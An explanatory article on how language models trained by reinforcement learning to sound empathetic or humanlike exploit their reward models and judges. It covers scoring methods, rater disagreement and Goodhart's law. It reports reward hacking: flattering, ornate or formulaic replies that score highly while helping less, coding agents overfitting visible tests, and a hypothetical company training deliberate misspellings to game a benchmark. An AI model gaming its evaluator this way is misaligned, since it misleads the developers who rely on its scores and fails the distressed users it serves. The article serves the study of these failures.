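# How language models trained to sound empathetic or human exploit their evaluators

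## How a language model is trained to sound empathetic or human

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Developers increasingly want that text to sound caring or human, but no program can check for these qualities the way it can check a sum. Developers therefore build an evaluator, usually a second language model, that scores each reply, and they train the first model to write replies that score higher. The first model tends to learn to exploit the evaluator's flaws, so its replies can become formulaic, overlong, flattering or even incoherent while their scores keep rising.

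In an invented exchange, a user writes that they are exhausted because their mother has been in hospital for three weeks, and they sit with her every night and start work at eight. One reply is, "What I hear is a weariness that has settled into your very bones, the quiet ache of someone who pours and pours and is never refilled." Another is, "Three weeks of that would flatten anyone. Could somebody else take even one night this week, so you can sleep?" The scoring model gives the first reply the higher score, even though it only restates the user's message in fancier language, while the second addresses the actual problem, which is the nights.

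Real training runs produce milder versions of this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) includes replies from a counselling model that the researchers trained at the company Sword Health. In one conversation, a person under stress says that praying is all they can do. The model lists the person's worries (a grandfather's health, the uncertainty, something due on Thursday), calls prayer their way of taking care of themselves, and asks whether they would like to talk about anything else. A second version, trained with penalties for habits of this kind, asks what the person prays for when they think of their grandfather.

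### Who trains for these qualities

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company NatureSelect built a chat companion meant to respond to a user's feelings and talk like a person. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the company SenseTime, study emotional support in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*. They object that most training methods in their field fix in advance what counts as a good reply, although a person's needs change during a conversation.

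The stakes are higher for counselling tools such as Sword Health's model, which writes the next reply in conversations with patients. Its training prompts come from a private set of 10,000 conversation samples.

A less visible group of researchers builds simulated users, language models that play the person in a conversation and may also report how that person feels. Researchers want to use them to train and test assistants without recruiting thousands of volunteers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, built one at MIT and Stanford, and *MIMESIS* (2026) describes two more, meant as training environments for other models. A good simulated user has to be as curt or muddled as real people are, so kindness is not the goal. General capability does not seem to help much. When Wang and colleagues asked the far larger GPT-5 to pass for a particular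 user, it did little better than their small model had done before any training. GPT-5's messages were wordy and full of hedges, and they read like an assistant's.

### Imitation, then trial and score

Training a model to sound empathetic or human usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects conversations with good replies and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those replies more probable. Zhang and colleagues generated some of their conversations with language models and collected the rest from pairs of people who chatted over four or five days, long enough to move from ice-breaking to familiarity. Editors then corrected robotic phrasing in the generated conversations and typing errors in the human ones. Wang and colleagues used messages from real users and paired each with another model's reasoning about why the user might have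 written it.

Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate existing text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies and learns only from the scores they receive. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and the model or person that scores its replies is the *evaluator*. Each round starts with a prompt, here the conversation up to the user's last message. The policy samples several replies, and the evaluator gives each a number. An update then shifts the policy's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with new prompts.

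Each sampled reply is a *rollout*. In some set-ups, a rollout is a whole conversation between the policy and a simulated user. Baldo and colleagues drew 32 prompts per step and sampled 16 replies to each, for 200 steps. Even this modest run produced 102,400 replies to score, far more than a team of psychologists could read, so the evaluator is nearly always a machine.

What the update needs to know is which replies beat the others. A common answer is the *group-relative advantage*: a reply's score minus the mean score of all the replies to the same prompt. Suppose the policy samples four replies to the exhausted user, with these invented scores:

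| Reply | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ornate restatement | 2.4 | +1.4 |
| "I'm so sorry, that sounds hard." | 1.0 | 0 |
| Suggestion to share out the nights | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| List of tips for better sleep | −0.2 | −1.2 |

The mean is 1.0. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, writes the basic update as a product:

change in weights ∝ advantage × (the direction that makes this reply more likely)

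Each update makes the policy more likely to produce replies with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one. The ornate restatement therefore becomes more likely, while the suggestion about the nights, the best of the four, becomes slightly less likely. One such update barely changes the policy, but thousands in the same direction give it a style.

In this scheme, the advantage is calculated for the whole reply and applied equally to every word in it. If a reply earns a high advantage for a perceptive question, training also reinforces any stock phrase it opens with. The advantage also depends only on how a reply compares with the others sampled in its group. Once all of them share a habit, that habit can't make one reply score better or worse than the rest, so even a perfect evaluator would provide no signal to discourage it.

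The original form of the method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This changes little in the table above, where +1.4 becomes about +1.5. But in a group that scored 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, the division turns a lead of one hundredth of a point into an advantage of about +1.4, the same as the ornate reply had before division. A lead that small is probably noise when the score measures something as subjective as warmth. Lambert describes the effect of the division as a bias towards prompts whose replies score alike, and Baldo and colleagues leave the division out.

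Many developers limit how much RL can change the policy. They keep a frozen copy of the policy from before RL and subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from that of the frozen copy. It depends on the size of the change, regardless of whether the change makes the policy better or worse.

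### Where the score comes from

One standard evaluator is a *reward model*, which developers fit to people's choices. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer takes a language model, attaches a small final layer that outputs one number r in place of text, and adjusts it so that the numbers predict the choices. The link between numbers and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

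P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. In the table, the ornate reply scores 1.6 higher than the suggestion about the nights, so the reward model gives a probability of sigmoid(1.6), or about 0.83, that an annotator would choose the ornate reply. Fitting minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. The loss is 0.18 if the annotator chose the ornate reply. It is 1.78 if they chose the other one, and fitting then moves the two scores towards the opposite order.

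The formula uses only the differences between scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score does not change the predictions, so a reward of 2.4 means nothing by itself. The formula also has no term for *why* an annotator chose a reply. If the preferred replies were also the longer ones, or tended to restate what the client had said, a reward model that gives high scores for length or restatement will predict the choices quite well. Even so, the predictions are imperfect. Sword Health's reward model, which was trained on clinical psychologists' annotations, reached 78% accuracy on test data.

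A *judge*, by contrast, is a language model that receives written criteria and one or more replies, and answers in words with a grade, a label such as "human" or "machine", or the name of the better reply. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that instructs the judge to compare replies on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, not to let length influence the verdict, and to give a short explanation before the verdict. Developers can also give the judge a rubric, which is a weighted checklist, and use the weighted share of items the judge ticks as the score. *PERM* (2026), a method for training empathetic replies, combines three such scores, one of which estimates whether the person seeking help would feel understood.

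Anyone can read a judge's standard in its prompt, and changing it takes a new sentence, whereas changing a reward model's standard takes new annotations. But nobody can tell from the prompt how the judge will apply the standard. Zhang and colleagues complain that verdicts depend heavily on the prompt's phrasing, and that a prompt can stop working when the provider updates the underlying model. After leading general-purpose models did badly at telling human lines from machine ones, they trained their own judges, which are language models that reason in writing before they decide.

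### Evaluator exploitation

The *target quality* is what the developer wants, such as a reply that helps a distressed person. The *proxy score* is the evaluator's number, which stands in for target quality during training. *Evaluator exploitation* means raising the proxy score through a flaw in the evaluator while target quality stagnates or falls. Most of the literature calls this "reward hacking" and links it to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a proxy as faulty when it fails to rank replies as the true objective would. This fits the arithmetic above, since overrating every reply by two points leaves the ranking unchanged and does no harm, while placing the ornate restatement above the useful suggestion does harm at every step. The term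 "exploitation" doesn't imply that the policy intends anything, because a faulty ranking and the update rule are enough to produce the effect.

A model that lacks the skill to do better may write the same bad replies as one that exploits its evaluator. Researchers can use the training record to tell the two apart, because a model that wrote better replies earlier in training did not lack the skill. Baldo and colleagues tested their counselling model during training with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays the patient and another grades the counsellor from 1 to 6. When they trained the model on the reward model alone, its grade peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of the run, while the reward model's score kept rising. Grades from two other judges of the same conversations also peaked early and then declined, which makes it less likely that the pattern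 was a quirk of the first grader.

*SpecBench* (2026) showed coding agents one set of tests and graded them on both that set and a hidden one. Weak and strong models both scored close to full marks on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, but every model had one.

Exploitation is hard to distinguish from cases where the developer asked for the wrong thing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that reward hacking often means optimising the objective exactly as the designers specified it. The evaluator has then made no mistake, so a more accurate one would not help. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to measure the two separately. They trained a policy on medical and science questions, with a judge ticking off rubric items, and then gave the same replies and rubrics to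 three stronger judges. When the training judge was weak, the three unanimously rejected 39% of the newly ticked medical items early in the run and 65% by the end. When it was strong, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Because all the judges used the same rubric, the rejected items count as errors in applying it, and therefore as exploitation.

Even after training with the strong judge, the model's replies were preferred over those from before training only when judges had the rubric. Judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's replies covered more of what the rubric listed, but they were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The problem here was the rubric, and the solution is to rewrite it.

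A preference reward model has no checklist to inspect, so it is harder to tell whether the policy exploited the reward model or the developer chose the wrong goal. If such a model ranks the ornate reply first, that ranking may or may not match the preferences of the psychologists whose choices it was trained on. A developer could check by showing them the reply. If they reject it, the reward model is wrong and the policy has exploited it. If they like it and the exhausted user still goes without sleep, the developer's mistake was treating the psychologists' preferences as the goal.

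## What scores for empathy and humanlikeness measure and miss

Whether training has improved a reply depends on which kind of empathy the developer meant. *Cognitive* empathy is understanding what another person thinks and feels. *Emotional* empathy is sharing the feeling. *Motivational* empathy, also known as empathic concern or compassion, is caring about the person enough to want their suffering to end. A person can have one kind without another, as when a skilled con artist reads a victim's feelings well but doesn't care about the victim.

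All of these are states of the person who empathises. An evaluator has only the reply and, at best, the recipient's reaction to it. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, therefore leave aside empathy as a trait and study how words may make someone feel empathised with. That still leaves a developer with three possible targets:

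- *Expressed empathy*: the text names the person's feelings or conveys warmth and concern.
- *Felt understanding*: the recipient comes away feeling understood.
- *Help*: the recipient is better off afterwards, for instance because they sleep more or finally see a doctor.

The ornate reply to the exhausted user meets the first target. It also meets the second for some users, but others would find it phony. The suggestion about sharing the nights comes closest to the third. A reply can also make someone feel understood while doing harm, for example by warmly agreeing when the user says their sister is too selfish to be worth asking.

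### Humanlikeness is a separate quality

A text is *humanlike* if readers cannot tell it from text that a person wrote. Zhang and colleagues built their humanlikeness reward on this definition. Their reward model classifies an utterance, with or without the conversation before it, as produced by a person or by a language model. Unlike the question of how empathetic a text is, the question of who produced it has a correct answer, because the developer knows where each training example came from, but judges often get it wrong.

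Humanlike replies need not be kind. "Ugh, hospitals are the worst. You still coming Saturday?" would pass as human but do nothing for the exhausted user. Kind replies that don't sound human are also common. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 participants compared AI replies with replies from selected human writers, including expert crisis responders. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when they knew which were written by AI. If the replies that readers find most compassionate differ from the ones people write, a reward for compassion may well push a policy away from human text.

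### What the instruments record

The preference labels behind Sword Health's reward model record a clinical psychologist's opinion of replies written to someone else. Baldo and colleagues value such labels because they can carry information that is hard to write down. Zhang and colleagues trust annotators less, arguing that a reply that seems natural to an expressive user may strike an avoidant one as intrusive, and that annotators who have to choose will drift towards their own taste. Their pipeline replaces the annotator's taste with a language model's guess about the user's. The model infers the user's preferences from the conversation and writes replies of graded quality to suit that user, and the annotator then checks the result.

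A rubric judge grades what its rubric lists. MindEval, the benchmark on which Sword Health's counselling model declined, has one of the more elaborate rubrics. A team at the same company built the benchmark with clinical psychologists (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025, *MindEval*). Each simulated patient has a detailed life history and talks with the model under test for 20 turns. The judge then grades the whole conversation on five axes, each out of 6, and the final grade is the mean of the five. The table lists the axes and the grades of the counselling model that Baldo and colleagues trained on the reward model alone.

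| Axis | What the judge grades | Best checkpoint | Last quarter of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | Correct use of therapeutic knowledge, suited to the patient | 3.66 | 3.54 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | Boundaries, respect, inclusiveness | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Assessment and response | Understanding the patient and adapting to them | 3.60 | 3.37 |
| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | Building a collaborative relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 |
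| AI-specific communication quality | Naturalness, wordiness, made-up facts | 3.29 | 2.52 |

The last axis accounts for half of the fall in the overall grade. Without it, the grade would have fallen by 0.19 points instead of 0.30, so how clearly a benchmark shows exploitation depends a good deal on what its designers thought to include.

Psychologists who read MindEval's conversations found that the simulated patients opened up quickly and accepted suggestions right away, which real people often don't. A model that gives poor advice therefore meets little resistance. Pombal and colleagues left out suicide risk and other crises. They had tried grading safety, but the models either behaved safely or refused to engage, so the grades barely varied. They accept that any such benchmark is a proxy for whether patients get better.

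*EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) began as a test of cognitive empathy alone. It gave models 60 questions about tense dialogues that GPT-4 had generated. The models had to estimate how intensely a character felt certain emotions, and their estimates were scored against reference values. The model never replies to anybody, so the test cannot show whether its replies would be safe or helpful over time, as *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) points out. Paech found that the scores correlate strongly with benchmarks of broad intelligence, which suggests that the test partly measures general ability.

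The current version, EQ-Bench 3, instead uses multi-turn role-plays of difficult situations such as relationship conflicts and workplace mediation, according to *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026). A judge model grades the replies from 0 to 20 on each of several qualities, including demonstrated empathy, warmth and humanlikeness.

The judge on this scale seems to grade humanlikeness by how articulate and considerate a reply is, rather than by whether it could pass for a person's. When the *PERM* team fine-tuned a small model on replies that people had written, its humanlikeness grade fell from 10.2 to 4.5. The team blames noise and uneven quality in the human replies, and the model may have imitated them badly, but it seems more likely that the grade fell because many people do not write articulate, considerate prose.

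PERM itself supplies a more structured score. It follows the *empathy cycle*, a theory that the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard set out in 1981, in which a supporter takes in another person's state and expresses that understanding, and the other person receives it. Each stage gets its own judge score. *Resonation* applies to an analysis that the model writes before its reply, and is high if the analysis identifies the person's feeling, its cause and the need behind it. *Expression* applies to the tone of the reply. For *reception*, the judge takes the recipient's side and estimates whether the reply would leave them feeling supported. The scores run from 0 to 1, and PERM combines them with a harmonic mean:

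empathy reward = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

A single low score lowers a harmonic mean more than an ordinary average. If a reply gets 1 for resonation, 1 for expression and 0.25 for reception, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 1 + 4) = 0.5. PERM then subtracts a penalty based on a *bystander* score for clarity, accuracy and freedom from repetition and flattery. The penalty is half the difference between 1 and this score, so a bystander score of 0.5 would cut the total from 0.5 to 0.25.

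The bystander score restrained warmth. When the researchers removed it, the trained model's warmth on EQ-Bench 3 rose from 12.7 to 13.1, but its overall grade fell from 66.6 to 64.9 out of 100. A test of warmth alone would therefore have ranked the worse model higher. Much of the drop in the overall grade was in practical emotional intelligence.

Reception comes closest to measuring whether someone feels understood, but no real recipient takes part. GPT-4o-mini predicts how the recipient would feel, given little more about them than a name, an age and a gender. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) adds information about the individual user to PERM, which may improve the prediction. In the PERM study, 68 people also compared replies. When judging empathy in difficult EQ-Bench 3 scenarios, they preferred the PERM model to one trained on a general-purpose reward model two-thirds of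 the time. In everyday dialogues, their preferences were evenly split.

None of these instruments measures whether the replies help users. To measure that, researchers would have to follow real users for weeks and compare them with people who had received different replies.

### How far raters agree

Developers check most of these scores against experts' judgements, so it matters whether experts agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models on eight five-point scales. They used the same detailed rubric and had practised with it together for 90 minutes. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across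 the eight scales, and researchers usually call anything under 0.40 poor. For empathy and validation it was 0.204. A second measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.024 for empathy, where zero means that raters agree only as often as they would by chance.

Part of the disagreement between raters comes from differences in leniency. On empathy, one psychiatrist's average was 1.24 points above another's, but a constant gap like that would not affect a preference reward model, which uses only the order of replies. The intraclass correlation also drops when replies are all about equally good, since there is less real variation to detect. This still matters for training, because in RL the evaluator has to rank a batch of similarly good replies that one policy wrote to one prompt.

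Interviews with the psychiatrists suggest that they also disagreed on substance. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and passed most replies that could not. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and never try again. The third gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, and so gave 92% of replies a 2. When the first psychiatrist gave a reply a 4 for boundaries, the third nearly always gave it a 2, and averaging those grades produces a 3 that neither would defend. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on ADHD. With only three raters, the study cannot show how common such splits are among psychiatrists, but it does show that they can occur despite training and a shared rubric.

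Kumar and colleagues found better agreement among experts in a different setting. Three experts used 21 questions from four frameworks to annotate 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Agreement was measured here by weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and the median was 0.58. The experts agreed most on features with visible markers in the text, such as practical advice (0.77) or an attempt to explore the person's experience (0.76). Kappa was only 0.29 for whether a reply communicates an understanding of the person's feelings, which is closer to what most people mean by empathy.

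Narrower questions seem to help raters agree even when the stakes are high. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety evaluation for mental health chatbots, reports agreement of 0.77 among practising clinicians after its designers cut down the questions and arranged them in a fixed sequence. But a narrow question is further from what the developer wants to know. For example, experts can agree that a reply contains advice without knowing whether the advice would work.

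Judge models can agree with experts about as much as experts agree with one another. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the median kappa between the experts and a judge model was 0.60. For MindEval, four psychologists and a judge model graded three therapist models that had the same simulated patients. Pairs of psychologists agreed on which of two models had done better 53% to 76% of the time, and the judge agreed with individual psychologists 56% to 77% of the time. The low ends of both ranges are only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

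Other studies of judge models have had uneven results. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected correlations between judge models and experts from 13 studies and found a median of 0.69 and a range of 0.40 to 0.94. On the safety of counselling replies, GPT-4o reached only 0.48. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four judge models with three experts on replies to 1,000 conversations. The judges graded too generously throughout. Their grades were reliable for guidance and informativeness, but less precise for empathy. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), a study of how models explain medical diagnoses, GPT graded emotional empathy about 0.3 points higher than Claude did, and the correlation between the two judges was below 0.5. Scores for cognitive empathy depended much less on the choice of judge.

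Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, distinguish three behaviours in supportive replies: soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's own account of who is to blame. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in its default manner, as a friend and as a therapist. The friend and the therapist both soothed more than the default. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less than the default, while the therapist endorsed less and reframed more.

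The researchers then showed 90 of the replies to 94 adults without saying who or what had written them. The readers missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both marked. They also rated the friend's and the therapist's replies as almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. The sample of endorsements is small, and the trained raters agreed only moderately on endorsement (kappa 0.40). Chi and colleagues also point out that endorsement can be right when someone has been treated unfairly. But it matters to the user whether a reply agrees that the sister is selfish or gently questions the idea, and a helpfulness rating may not reflect that difference.

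### Rated higher, chosen less often

Even a perfect record of how people rate replies would miss their preference for receiving empathy from a human. In the first study of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), 152 people imagined themselves in painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI", then read and rated a reply that really came from that source.

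Participants picked the human deck 57% of the time, yet rated the AI replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. In three more studies, participants picked the human deck 58% to 62% of the time and again rated the AI replies higher. The gap in ratings shrank to about 0.2 points when the human replies came from crisis responders and other writers selected for quality. In the last study, participants described events from their own lives and later received replies to them. They still chose people more often and rated the AI replies higher for empathy and for making them feel heard.

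Participants chose before reading anything, so their choices reflect the source they wanted, not what they thought of the text. The preference for people was also mild, and about a quarter of participants in the first and last studies mostly chose AI. The human option was always a stranger, so nobody could choose a friend. Still, the choices favored people while the ratings favored AI, and only the ratings could serve as a reward for a reply. A policy trained on them would learn what people like to read, but not that they wish to hear from a person.

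A rating also depends on facts outside the text. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people found medical advice less empathic when a label attributed it to AI, with or without human help. The effect was small, but an evaluator that reads only the reply cannot detect it.

### Whether the empathy has to be real

Some critics argue that a language model can only imitate empathy because it has no feelings to share and no motive to relieve suffering. They consider its expressions of concern fake, and some also consider them deceptive. Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) recounts a related argument by the scholar Anat Perry that a person's empathy signals to recipients that they matter because it takes emotional effort, which an AI system does not make.

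The findings of Wenger and colleagues support only part of this argument. Participants rated replies as more empathetic when they perceived more effort in them, but they perceived more effort in the AI replies than in the human ones. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or actually perceived effort in the text.

On the opposing view, empathy should be judged by whether the recipient feels comforted, validated or cared for. Cameron argues in the interview that when people say an AI's expressions of empathy are valuable to them, researchers should give that some credence. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, separates the value of empathy from the recipient's attitude to whoever offers it. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child sees the parent as genuinely empathetic, and therapy can benefit people who distrust psychologists. By the same reasoning,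 a recipient's approval of a reply does not prove that it did them good.

Evaluator exploitation can be defined without settling this dispute, because the definition does not refer to what the model feels. If the target is an effect on the recipient, such as how much the exhausted user sleeps over the next two weeks, exploitation means that training raises the score through a flaw in the evaluator while sleep stays the same or gets worse. If the critics are right, every reply is an imitation throughout training, so the lack of feeling cannot explain why replies get worse during it. A critic may still object to offering people such a system at all, but a more accurate evaluator would not answer that objection.

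The definition does require specifying which effect the developer wants. A policy that earns higher ratings has done what the developer wanted if the developer only wants recipients to rate replies as comforting and trains on those ratings. But if the developer wants the user to get some sleep, or to ask the sister after all, the recipient's rating is another proxy for that effect.

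## Why a rising score can come with falling quality

Sword Health's reward model was useful early in the counselling model's training but misleading later, because the replies it had to score changed while the reward model stayed the same.

Goodhart's law originally concerned changes of this kind. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, warned that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the collapse can happen:

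- *Regressional*: every proxy contains some error, so picking the highest score also means picking a lucky error. Of two equally good replies to the exhausted user, one wins because it happens to contain a phrase that the judge overrates.
- *Extremal*: the highest scores go to replies unlike any on which people checked the score. Counsellors who name a client's feeling may well write better replies than those who ignore it, but nobody has compared replies that name it in every sentence.
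- *Causal*: the proxy and the target go together for some underlying reason, and changing the proxy alone leaves the target where it was. People who have listened carefully tend to mention details, such as the day of a hospital appointment. A policy can learn to repeat details without working out why they matter to the person.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with other goals acts on the proxy. If a company knows that a benchmark treats misspellings as a sign of a human writer, it can train its chat companion to misspell words and climb the ranking.

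Several of these usually operate at once, but they don't all have the same effect on quality.

### How much of a high score is luck

Suppose that a reply's score is its quality plus an independent error, and that both vary normally with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the quality to expect behind a score. In this case it reduces to:

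expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) = score / 2

Suppose a developer uses *best-of-n sampling*, which means sampling n replies and keeping the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so with n = 16 the chosen reply scores about 2.5 on average. Half of that, 1.25, is quality, and the other half is evaluator error. A perfect evaluator would have picked a reply with an average quality of 1.77.

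The score exaggerates the improvement, but quality does improve, and sampling more replies improves it further. Gao and colleagues point out that quality can never fall in this model. A fall would need another cause, possibly a scoring error that is occasionally enormous.

Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a string of text that greatly inflates the reward model's score. The inflation is so large, and varies so much, that quality no longer affects which of these replies wins. The last column of the table shows the winner's quality in this case.

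| Replies sampled | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's quality, normal errors | Winner's quality, rare enormous errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

An inflated reply turns up less than 2% of the time among 16 replies, 63% of the time among 1,000, and practically always among 10,000. With 10,000 replies, the winner is no longer better on average than one picked at random.

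In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike normal distributions. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the score a reply must reach eventually brings average quality back to where it started. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score among the top scores tends to mean a worse reply.

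A KL penalty does not always help. Suppose the policy produces a reply worth 10,000 points once in every 1,000 attempts and otherwise writes as before. Its average score rises by about 10, but the penalty stays small because the output distribution barely changes, as long as the original policy already wrote such replies occasionally.

Enormous errors are probably not the usual reason why quality falls. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, and roughly normal in most tests. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would overrate. Using the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have required a large KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophe altogether, and many judges grade on a bounded scale.

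Ordinary errors can be large, however. In the worked example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71, and choosing by score captures 71% of the gain that perfect choices would bring. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts and compared its scores with reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 across all the replies, but much of that reflected agreement about which prompts had good replies. Among replies to the same prompt, it was only 0.27. Choosing by GPT-5's score captured 21% of the possible gain, partly because it gave two-thirds of the pairs identical scores. In a separate test, asking which of two replies was better raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%.

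Landesberg studied selection and did no training. But the group-relative advantage in RL, like selection, depends only on differences between replies to the same prompt. A judge's overall correlation with human experts can therefore overstate how well the judge would work as a reward.

### When the replies leave familiar ground

Extremal error explains falling quality even when no score is a fluke, and researchers saw it long before they trained chatbots to comfort people. ROUGE is a metric that scores a summary by the words and short phrases it shares with a human-written one. Among ordinary summaries, more overlap tends to mean a better summary, but a summary can also contain the right words in sentences that are hard to read. When researchers used RL to raise ROUGE directly, the scores went up and the summaries became less readable.

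Gao and colleagues used reward models to measure how such a decline unfolds. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of replies, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's replies.

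They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The KL divergence is an average over the optimised policy's replies of the logarithm of how many times more probable each reply has become. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

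RL: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that improvement. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score is 0.75 at d = 1 and peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 replies. The score falls back to zero at d = 4, but getting there would take about 24 million samples per prompt, so best-of-n is more likely to waste computation past the peak than to undo the whole gain.

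RL can move the policy much further from its starting point, because each update builds on the last. With the same two constants, the RL formula peaks at a d of about 20. This comparison is only illustrative, since Gao and colleagues fitted separate constants for the two methods and warn against using KL divergence to compare them. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike.

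Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in a mainly to regressional error, and b mainly to extremal error. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which fits the idea that they handle unfamiliar replies better. Despite the difference in size, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions still held at n = 60,000.

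These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but later studies found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence for the extremal explanation. Across four language models and 15 datasets, replies that exploited the reward model were outliers in its internal representation, far from the replies the policy wrote before RL.

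The survey by Wang and colleagues cites a result that quality inevitably improves and then declines under a broad class of methods like best-of-n. This result can't hold for every kind of scoring error, since quality never declines when the errors are independent and normally distributed.

### Newer reward models and judges

How far a developer can safely optimise depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a modern version of the gold-model experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies learned from up to 300,000 comparisons. The attainable gain in gold score was roughly proportional to:

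√(min(log M, K))

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more quality and may reduce it. Collecting more comparisons raises this limit slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, and its square root by only 12%. This is a rough guide because the full formula has other constants, but a company that needs clinical psychologists to make the comparisons would pay for ten times the work to get a modest improvement.

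In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the grades of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on a scale from 0 to 9. They then used the small judges' grades as the reward. With judges that graded immediately, the training judge's grades again rose while the large model's grades began to fall. A bounded scale may prevent the catastrophic case, but it evidently did not prevent this divergence.

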